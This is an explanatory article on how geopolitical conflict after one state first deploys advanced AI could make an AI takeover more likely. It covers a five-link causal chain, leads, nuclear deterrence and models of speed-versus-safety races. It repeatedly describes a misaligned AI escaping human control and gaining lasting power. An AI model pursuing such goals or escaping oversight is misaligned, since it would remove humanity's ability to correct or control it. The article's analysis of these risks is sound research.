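# Global turbulence between the first deployment of advanced AI and a possible AI takeover

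## What global turbulence means and where the idea comes from

Global turbulence, in writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), is a condition in which rapid change and conflict strain institutions, weaken agreements, and make coordination and long-range planning harder. In the scenario behind this worry, a state, or a company backed by one, is the first to use a decisively more capable AI. Other powers fear that its lead could grow until nobody can resist it, so while they still can, they rush to catch up or try to steal or destroy the technology. The leader hurries too. Governments that might have agreed on inspections or a slower pace stop trusting one another. Then a hastily built AI system turns out to have goals that nobody intended and escapes human control, while the states that would need to act together against it are preoccupied with their rivalry.

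This story combines ideas from three bodies of work. The word "turbulence" comes from writing on AI policy that contains little about war. The idea of frightened rivals comes from the study of why states fight, and the idea of an AI that escapes control comes from a separate literature.

### The word and its first users

The term "global turbulence" derives from a paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn. They wrote the first version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (2016), at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They revised it as *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), and Oxford University Press published it in a 2020 collection on the ethics of AI. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The three simply assume that it may arrive this century and ask what should then matter more in politics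 than it does now.

Bostrom and colleagues start with the weight a person gives a public policy goal today and consider how that weight should change under the special circumstances of a transition to superintelligence. They look for goals whose weight shifts in the same direction for people of very different politics, and they call the map of these shifts a "vector field". Reducing turbulence is one such goal.

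Bostrom and colleagues discuss turbulence under "efficiency", which they use to mean whatever protects or increases the total benefits, however those are divided. They argue in a single paragraph that a machine intelligence revolution would bring change faster and larger than existing institutions could easily absorb, and that people would lose gains that cooperation could otherwise have brought them. The loss might be a temporary dip in welfare or a greater risk of a worse long-term outcome. Their resulting requirement, "non-turbulence", is that the path to superintelligence should avoid excessive efficiency losses from "chaos and conflict", and that political systems should keep order and adapt.

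The paper later considers how turbulence could change the distribution of wealth and influence. Upheaval can concentrate both in fewer hands. It can also produce what the paper calls permutation, in which future rank has less and less to do with present rank, so people who are now rich and powerful may become poor and weak. A footnote adds that technological churn could reshuffle military power too, and that a state might be unable to protect itself by diversifying its forces or by using its present strength to bargain for a lasting settlement. This is the closest the paper comes to the scenario's frightened rivals. A state that expects to fall behind and cannot bargain its way to safety has a motive to act while it still can, though Bostrom and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

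They also don't describe anyone attacking a leader. They do discuss the race to build superintelligence and how it harms safety, but under a separate heading on catastrophic failures of global coordination. That passage treats a commanding lead as a possible remedy, whereas in the scenario above the lead starts the trouble. They suggest that if coordination were about to fail disastrously, it might be wise to favour paths that give some actor enough of an advantage to stabilize the world.

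Bostrom and colleagues leave out attacks partly on purpose. They keep only recommendations that everyone could endorse, and their example of one they would discard is advice to put more emphasis on attacking each other. Superintelligence might well give two rivals stronger reasons to harm each other, but a general recommendation to do so would benefit nobody. This filter applies only to advice, however. They could still have listed preventive war as a danger but did not, so the paper is not a source for the whole scenario.

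The adjective "global" came with a change of subject. In February 2018 Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, summarized a forthcoming book chapter, which appeared as *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) in a collection on AI safety and security. Sotala complained that discussion of AI risk relied too heavily on one scenario, in which a laboratory builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He wanted a list of alternatives, any one of which could end badly. Some of them don't end in a takeover. For example, an AI might strike too early and kill hundreds of millions of people without ever gaining control.

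Sotala briefly argues that a disaster of that kind could contribute to global turbulence, a situation that challenges existing institutions and makes coordination and long-term planning more difficult. He adds that another AI project that got out of control in those conditions could fail even more catastrophically. He cites a 2017 version of the paper by Bostrom and colleagues for the idea of turbulence, so the paper included it before the 2018 revision.

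The second half of that argument is new. Bostrom and colleagues had treated turbulence mainly as a source of waste, with a worse long-run outcome as one possible form of the damage. Sotala argues that it can turn a catastrophe that humanity would survive into one that it might not. His order of events differs from the scenario's, however. An AI causes the first disaster, turbulence follows, and in a second failure an AI exploits that turbulence. His account doesn't require any quarrel between states. He does describe actors who strike early for fear that others will strike first, but they are AI systems competing with other AI systems.

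Later writers have used the word in other ways. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report on legal tools, uses it only for the difficulty of making long-term agreements in the face of radical change from AI. Bostrom and colleagues treat that difficulty as an effect of turbulence. The report also notes that the bigger the expected change, the more valuable such agreements are and the harder they are to write. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, groups turbulence with inequality and authoritarianism, and has mostly domestic shocks in mind: labour's falling share of income, polarized communication, and surveillance that makes a dictatorship harder to dislodge.

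### Strategic advantage, misalignment and takeover

Two thresholds define the kind of lead the scenario needs. The upper one is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He had an AI in mind, but his paper with Dafoe and Flynn also applies the term to whoever controls the AI. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) sets a much lower bar, using the term for an AI that is well above human level in some relevant domains.

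The other threshold is Sotala's "major strategic advantage", which is a level of advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. By catastrophic he means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. He introduced this threshold because an AI could be dangerous without ever achieving domination, for example if it destroyed most of humanity and perished in the attempt.

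A lead between the two thresholds is large enough to do terrible harm but too small to settle the contest. However, the lower threshold was defined for AI systems and is hard to apply to states. Any state with a large nuclear arsenal can already kill ten million people, and Sotala himself remarks that whoever controls such an arsenal could start a world war with no more than human intelligence. Taken literally, the definition implies that several governments have held a major strategic advantage for decades. A rival's AI would alarm these governments because it might change relative power, especially if it threatened their ability to retaliate. The definition doesn't account for such changes because it measures only harm.

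An actor that fully used a decisive advantage would create a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Under this definition, people or machines could run it.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI takeover, in which a misaligned AI can overpower humanity, from takeover by the humans who control superintelligence. In an AI takeover, AI systems hold lasting control of the world, and no group of people does. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers or users intended. Alignment is the task of giving AI agents goals that match the intentions of the people they act for. Dafoe describes it as one part of the broader problem of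 controlling what an advanced AI does.

A misaligned AI could harm people without being hostile to them or even especially interested in them. As Vold and Harris reconstruct it, the usual argument rests on two claims. The first is that a system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals, so a very capable AI could pursue almost anything. The second is that almost any intelligent system is likely to converge on certain intermediate goals, such as improving itself, because they help it achieve its other goals. Some of these intermediate goals would conflict with human interests.

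The rivals in the scenario fear a human takeover by the leader. If the scenario is right, what they do to prevent it makes an AI takeover more likely.

### The chain and its five links

Surveys of AI risk tend to divide this scenario into parts. Vold and Harris examine loss of control, disruption from an arms race and the weaponization of AI as three separate arguments. They also borrow a division of risks into accidents (a system behaves in unintended ways), structural risks (a technology makes the political or military environment more dangerous) and misuse. The turbulence scenario begins as a structural risk and ends as an accident. Dafoe sorts extreme risks into four clusters, and the scenario includes parts of all four: turbulence is in the first, great-power war in the second, control and alignment in the third, and cutting corners on safety under competition in the fourth. These divisions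 are sensible for a survey, but they make it easy to overlook the possibility that one risk causes the next.

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* gives a strategic motive for attack. It argues that an actor who realizes that another will soon be capable of taking over the world has an interest in destroying that rival first. On this view, the expectation alone is dangerous, even if the feared AI turns out to be impossible to build. Similar reasoning appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. In the collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. James Fearon,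 another contributor, doubts that AGI would free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Both could be right, in which case states could go to war over a capability that nobody was going to have.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes a possible "AI cold war dynamic" in which rivalry raises the chance of physical conflict and diverts resources from other pressing problems, including existential risks.

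Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give the fullest recent account combining these ideas in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a race between the United States and China carries three dangers: the other side may win, the race may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of AI altogether. A state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". The turbulence scenario adds the claim that these dangers are linked in a sequence, in which fear that the other side will win leads to war, and war makes losing control of AI more likely.

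Put in order, the scenario has five links:

1. **The lead.** The first deployer gains an advantage that is large enough to frighten its rivals, yet for some time too small to settle the contest.
2. **The race.** Rivals try to catch up, the leader tries to stay ahead, and both give up some safety for speed.
3. **The attack.** At least one rival tries to sabotage or destroy the leader's AI programme. This would be a preventive attack, meant to stop the leader from becoming stronger later, and the leader cannot make a believable promise not to use its future power.
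4. **The loss of coordination.** Conflict and rapid change together produce global turbulence, and the cooperation that might have kept AI systems under human control breaks down.
5. **The opening.** A misaligned AI gains lasting control that it could not have gained in a calmer world.

Any of the five can fail while the others hold. The first fails if the lead is too small to frighten anyone or too large for anyone to contest. Rivals may race for years without fighting. States may fight and still keep a working arrangement on AI. Even a world in complete disorder is in no danger from AI systems that are well aligned or too weak to exploit the disorder.

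The probability of the whole story is therefore a product in which each factor takes the earlier links as given:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1 to 3) × P(5 | 1 to 4)

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that a disaster requiring several conditions at once can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Multiplying the probabilities of five conditions gives about 33 per cent if each is 80 per cent likely, and about 3 per cent if each is 50 per cent likely. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the actual risk.

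Estimating each link in isolation and multiplying the results would be a mistake, because the links share causes. If one power has already bombed another's data centres, trust was low to begin with, so the fourth link is more probable given the third than it would be on its own. Turbulence also doesn't require every link. A race without an attack might wear down cooperation badly enough to cause it, and so might a sudden attack without much of a race, but the product leaves out both paths.

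AI takeover could happen in a peaceful world as well, and for that reason the product overstates what turbulence contributes along this path. The quantity of interest is a difference. Let T stand for turbulence and A for AI takeover. Then the amount that turbulence adds to the risk is

P(T) × [P(A | T) − P(A | not T)]

In an invented example, if turbulence has a probability of 30 per cent, and the chance of takeover is 10 per cent with it and 6 per cent without it, turbulence adds 1.2 percentage points to the overall chance of takeover. If the two chances were equal, it would add nothing, however violent the conflict. This calculation overstates the effect of turbulence if a third factor, such as a very fast jump in AI capability, would both unsettle states and make AI harder to control. Part of the gap between 10 and 6 per cent would then be due to that factor, and would remain even if governments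 avoided conflict.

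## How large the first deployer's lead could be, and how long rivals could contest it

The turbulence scenario begins with a lead large enough to frighten rivals but too small to stop them from contesting it. How likely such a lead is depends partly on how fast AI improves and partly on how much military power a better AI would provide.

### Lags and takeoffs

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made the standard argument that the leading project's advantage depends on how long the takeoff (the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it) lasts compared with the usual lag between a leading project and its nearest follower. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish it before anyone else has started. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none gaining an overwhelming lead. A takeoff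 of some months could go either way.

Bostrom took his examples of lags between rivals mostly from the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb about 49 months after the United States did. The gap between the superpowers was about 36 months for the fusion bomb and 60 for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads, but only four for satellites, four for intercontinental missiles and one for putting a person into space. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technology. Six cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and none of these technologies could speed up its own development, whereas AI might.

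Spies often helped the laggard in these races, and better spying might shorten future lags. Bostrom doubted that lags could shrink to nothing, because even a rival who can watch everything the leader does may still need months to switch to the leader's approach. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to this chapter of the book, one commenter objected that a spy who had the leader's code could simply run it. The objection is a good one for present-day AI, because whoever steals a finished model can use it at once, given enough chips.

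Some simple arithmetic shows why the length of a lag says little on its own. Suppose that capability doubles every T months, and that the follower traces the same curve L months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

| Lag (L) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
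| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |

The size of the leader's advantage depends on how many times capability doubles during the lag. With a six-month lag, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rivals if capability doubles yearly, and 64 times as capable if it doubles monthly.

Bostrom expected the doubling time of an AI system's capability to change. He modeled the rate of improvement as the skilled effort that goes into improving the system ("optimization power") divided by how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Once the AI supplies more of that effort than everyone else combined, a point he called the crossover, each gain speeds up the next. In one of his illustrative curves, capability doubles every 18 months up to the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover. Bostrom expected physical limits to break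 the pattern before then.

If a follower is six months behind on that curve, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.3 when it reaches the crossover. The factor is 2.3 a year after the crossover, about 8 after 17 months, and nearly 70 three days before the curve goes to infinity. The gap would look tolerable to the follower for most of that time, and the follower would then have a few weeks to react. The exact figures mean little because they come from a toy model, but they show how a lead that stays at six months can grow from a small advantage into an overwhelming one.

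### Why a lag may buy less than this suggests

The formula measures a lead in capability, which is not the same as a lead in power. If military power rose only with the fourth root of capability (an invented figure), a 64-fold lead in capability would give only a 2.8-fold lead in military power. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would find few easy victories in war because opponents adapt, which is a reason to expect diminishing returns there. Returns may also diminish in AI research. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the doubling time lengthens and the same lag gives the first deployer a smaller lead in capability.

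Hardware also limits how quickly the first deployer's lead can grow. Software can improve at electronic speed, but Bostrom himself expected growth that relies on new computers and factories to take longer. AI might design better chips, but someone would still have to manufacture them.

In Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with an advantage will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the advantage is enormous. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This is a strong argument against a small company taking over the world, but a much weaker one against a superpower doing so, because a state that starts with a quarter of world output needs only a threefold gain to match all the others combined, provided it can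 keep the gain to itself.

The first deployer might not be able to keep its lead. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes this view but first summarizes the case for it, which is that growth will be continuous, trade and theft will spread it, and coalitions will form to offset whoever is in front. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* says that if AI is a technology like cars or stealth bombers, a country that falls behind can steal it and catch up, and it is hard to see why anyone must "win".

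Bostrom suggested that a follower who falls too far behind may lose the benefit of copying the leader, as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the leader's shelter from the wind. A distant follower may no longer understand what the leader is doing, or may lack the equipment to copy it. An advanced AI project might also leak less than a human one, because AI workers don't become disgruntled and sell secrets. It is doubtful how well this reasoning applies now, because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, doesn't need to understand them.

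Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most thorough case that AI will take decades to transform economies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building applications, and both from adoption, which requires people and organizations to change how they work. Electric dynamos barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject fast takeoffs and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

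Parts of the essay are out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be modest, whereas Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, call the role of coding agents in building AI crucial. The essay's main argument survives, since Narayanan and Kapoor meant it to hold however fast the methods improve. It implies that the lag that matters between rival states is the one between the systems they have in use. A country whose laboratories are six months ahead could still be level with its rival in deployed systems, or behind, if its armed forces adopt AI slowly. However, much of the delay the essay describes comes from safety testing and regulation, and a government that feared for its survival might waive both.

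### The present gap and the pace of progress

The current gap between the leading states is hard to establish. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) write that the United States has several advantages in AI development, and they think a small lead could compound into a much larger one. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage writes that companies' decisions already shift the competitive balance within weeks or months.

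The evidence on the doubling time is firmer. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites research by the evaluation group METR, which found that AI's ability to complete complex tasks on its own was doubling every seven months. At that pace, a three-month lag would put the leader ahead by a factor of 1.3, and a twelve-month lag by a factor of 3.3. However, the cited figures run only to February 2025, and the length of tasks an AI can finish is only one measure of its capability.

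Even a careful comparison of public models would not show how far apart the United States and China are, because companies or governments on either side may be holding back stronger ones. Two states with equally good models could also differ greatly in how many copies they can run. A state considering war would care more about hidden models and the number of copies than about benchmark scores, but could observe little of either. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is difficult to count, and that current tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about which was ahead.

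It is less clear whether AI has begun to shorten its own doubling time. Rendall and colleagues think coding agents now matter so much in AI engineering that the early stages of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one, are arguably already visible.

AI may be doing a growing share of the work without speeding up overall progress, because the remaining improvements are getting harder to find. Only the pace of progress matters for the size of a lead. But a steady pace is not very reassuring, because the gap in Bostrom's model also looks harmless until late.

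### Nuclear weapons as a limit on the lead

A lead over a nuclear power is decisive only if it removes that power's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AI, even superintelligence, is unlikely to do this. The leader would need either a first strike that disarms the enemy or a nearly perfect defence against any surviving weapons.

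A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of pieces of hardware and many people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Suppose the enemy has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all of them is then 13 per cent, rising to 82 per cent if the chance for each launcher is 99.9 per cent. The attacker would have no real-world test to show whether 99 or 99.9 per cent was right. Fearon's central point is that a cleverer computer can't supply the missing data.

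Meanwhile the defender can make the task harder by using decoys to multiply the targets. If a commander picks a route by tossing a coin in private, no machine can predict the route without information about the toss. Governments can cut command networks off from outside connections and distribute codes on paper. Fearon relays a suggestion to keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, in case AI makes them easy to find in the oceans.

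Fearon thinks perfect defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, smugglers could bring in a bomb, and an undersea drone could carry one to a port. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new dangers. He also admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or extort the people who run a nuclear arsenal.

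Fearon's argument implies that even explosive economic growth would not let the leader conquer a nuclear rival. North Korea's economy is tiny next to South Korea's or America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon allows that AI could help its owner seize territory that a nuclear opponent values less than its own survival. He also thinks that if only one side could repair its own cyber weaknesses and disable the enemy's command systems, its conventional operations could become much stronger, at least for a time. These advantages would be enough to frighten a rival, but they would fall well short of domination.

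Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani reached a similar conclusion in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. The summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, gives an example: if Russia had 1,500 usable warheads, a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave 75, and few leaders would accept that risk. Patell and Guest report that a forthcoming study by Coates also finds a decisive strategic advantage unlikely, even for a state that alone possesses powerful AI. That state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which requires meeting several demanding technical conditions at once.

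Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposite view. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will confer a decisive military advantage. He considers it plausible that a lead of only months would be enough during a rapid intelligence explosion, and expects the advantage to hold "even against nuclear deterrents". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 survey preprint by Amadori and colleagues, quotes him alongside Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who liken a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Unlike the Aztecs, however, nuclear-armed rivals have the means to destroy the leading state's cities.

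Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been prohibitively expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford a dense network of radar satellites to spot mobile launchers and the wakes of submarines, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the moral restraint on launching one.

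Pimpale's numbers don't fully support this conclusion. In his illustration, an attacking missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold cut he forecasts would leave the two weapons costing the same. He supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, where research, administration and sales make up between half and two-thirds of spending. Removing all of that spending would make rockets two or three times cheaper, so a tenfold cut would also require the cost of materials, components and production to fall by two-thirds or more. Pimpale does expect savings there, since much of the price of a component reflects design and testing. But he also assumes that the laggard's costs stay the same, whereas a country with AI only a few months behind would soon be building cheaper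 missiles and decoys of its own.

According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, military progress has so far been slow enough for rivals to secure their ability to retaliate, but automated research might outpace them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that work on the first Columbia-class submarine, the next American missile submarine, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. A paper from OpenAI imagines that AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster by 2030. In that scenario, before the last of the twelve boats first went to sea, the science would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of the class's service.

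Fearon's countermeasures only help a country that deploys them in time. Many are fairly quick to deploy, such as decoys and isolated networks, which take less time than submarines. The leader would also need time to build and launch thousands of satellites. On anything like present timetables, Fearon has the stronger argument. If AI compressed decades of weapons development into a year or two, nobody could be confident of the outcome, including the government considering a first strike.

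### How long a contest could last

Disagreement about the first deployer's lead often reflects a wider disagreement about AI. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines: dominance, extinction and replacement. Believers in dominance expect the first owner of superintelligence to keep control of it and neutralize opponents easily. Believers in extinction expect AI to advance about as fast and become about as powerful, but think humanity will lose control of it. Believers in replacement, a view that fits Narayanan and Kapoor, expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the economic and political order.

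If rivals stay a fixed time behind the leader and AI capability doubles at a fixed interval, the ratio of the leader's capability to theirs stays the same. The ratio grows if progress accelerates, or if the leader improves faster than its followers do at the same stage. The dominance doctrine's claim that any gap can only grow once AI can do its own research therefore needs an extra assumption of this kind.

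*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a world of rapidly shifting power can't last long. Several groups are unlikely to hold a decisive advantage one after another, because one of them would use it to entrench itself. By multiplying rough guesses, the author estimates a 17 per cent chance that one nation comes to dominate, a 25 per cent chance that no nation gains a decisive advantage for the rest of the century, and a 58 per cent chance that an existential catastrophe destroys or disempowers humanity. The author expects one of these outcomes to take hold soon after the first superintelligence, which the author thinks has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2031.

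The argument shows that a decisive advantage would be unlikely to pass from one holder to another, but not that a lesser lead must be brief. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the United States once had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and did not use it to conquer the world. The essay also allows that a moratorium, or a standoff in which each side threatens to sabotage the other's AI, could hold for a few decades, which most governments would consider a long time.

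The contest may not end at a single moment. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, and that China would probably keep its position if its AI stayed nearly as good. A follower can contest the lead if it catches up before the leader turns better AI into usable power. Suppose the follower is six months behind and the leader needs three years to build its satellites and interceptors. For the last two and a half of those years, the follower has AI as good as the leader had when it began, and can use it to develop countermeasures. The lead becomes secure only if AI shortens construction to less than the follower's lag, if the capability gap widens faster than the follower can close it, or if the follower has too few chips to use what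 it has learned or stolen.

Patell and Guest suggest that adversaries might regard an American advantage as temporary because they expect to catch up or to find strengths elsewhere. A government that believes this has good reason to wait. If a government doesn't believe it, a slower satellite deployment gives it more time to decide whether to attack.

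## How attempts to catch up lower safety

A government that has fallen behind in AI can spend more and work faster, copy the leader's methods, or steal its models. These responses are far less violent than an attack, but they all shrink the lead, which leaves the leader less time for precautions.

### Copying, theft and the option to pause

One way to copy a competitor's model is distillation, which means training a new model on the competitor's answers and requires only ordinary customer access. Stealing the weights yields the whole model, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that companies can soon prevent such theft. They say most observers put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. They also say a few months of quick fixes would not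 get companies to level four or five.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage notes that a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that American authorities arrested a Chinese national whom they accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. He adds that in 2025 Anthropic had only recently claimed to be safe from sophisticated non-state attackers. Theft by a state looks feasible on this evidence, though Brundage doesn't argue that any of these incidents closed a gap between two countries.

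Developers who publish their work give rivals much of what they could otherwise get by theft. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* argued that if everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the frontier. The leader then can't pause without losing its lead. Suppose that a method for controlling an AI takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the system works. A leader that is nine months ahead would still be three months ahead after doing this work, but one that is three months ahead would end up three months behind.

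When rivals are close behind, the leader also loses the option of using a safe but inferior AI. Bostrom's example is a safety method that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. A developer far ahead could accept that for a while and use the time to find a better method or reach an agreement with everyone else, but a developer in a close race would lose its lead. The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely at least one of them will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

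Although Bostrom had reservations about openness, he thought that sharing safety techniques was probably good, and that wider access to AI made it less likely that a small group would capture the benefits. He doubted that many AI systems of similar strength would keep one another in check, as some people hope, partly because systems built from the same code may share the same flaw. This problem is greatest with theft, because a stolen model has all the flaws of the original.

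### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the trade-off between speed and safety into a small mathematical game. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is

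x − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team's safety level is s, its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. Only the winner's safety level matters, because no other team gets to switch on an AI.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution helps a team at most as much as one extra point of capability. That rarely changes the result if capabilities range up to 10, but it can change almost any result if they range only up to 0.5.

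Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. For two teams, the winner's safety level depends on what the teams know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, s = µ/(2e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, s = x/(1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public, s = Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's margin in capability.

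Safety can't exceed 1, so any larger result counts as 1.

In one example, two bitter enemies, North and South, compete with e = 1 and µ = 2. North has a capability of 1.2 and South has 0.9. If neither knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose full safety, and North wins with no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, North chooses a safety level of 0.6 and South chooses 0.45. North still wins, because its capability minus its safety level is 0.6 and South's is 0.45, but the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

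If both capabilities are public, South loses nothing by abandoning all precautions, since it regards a win for North as no better than a disaster. That would give South a score of 0.9. To win, North must therefore keep its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. If South now stole enough to raise its capability to 1.1, and North knew it, North's safety would fall to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would be 90 per cent.

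Knowing a rival's capability can also make the race safer. If South had a capability of only 0.2, North would still choose a safety level of 0.6 as long as it knew nothing about South. Once North learned that it was a full point ahead, it could choose complete safety without falling behind.

Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might assign gives the overall danger. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues yield these chances of disaster:

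| Race | No information | Each team knows only its own capability | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity generally makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know least about capabilities. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams skimp on safety and strong ones don't, so the winner skimps only if every team is weak. When everything is public, even a very strong leader skimps if another team is close behind. As µ grows, the chance that both of two teams are weak falls as 1/µ², while the chance that they are close together falls only as 1/µ. The third row is an exception, because public information is safer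 than private when skill counts for little and enmity is moderate.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability by pointing out that AI researchers knew their resources but had no idea how hard the problem was. That was reasonable in 2013, but it is harder to believe of companies with working systems to test. The game also leaves out luck, so a team that is even slightly ahead is certain to win.

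### Luck, waiting and reckless laggards

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version a team whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a score advantage of 0.3, a team wins 57 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 86 per cent of the time if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the game turns back into the one that Armstrong and colleagues analysed.

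In an example with high enmity (e = 0.9), Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is above about 6, where small advantages nearly settle the race. When m is lower, luck plays a larger part, so cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by less, and two evenly matched teams that know each other's capabilities become more careful. Whatever the value of m, a race is at least as safe when neither team knows any capability, even its own, as when each knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the technology is an improved version of something that already exists. AI may now fit that description, if Brundage is right that progress comes mainly from applying more computing power and data to known methods.

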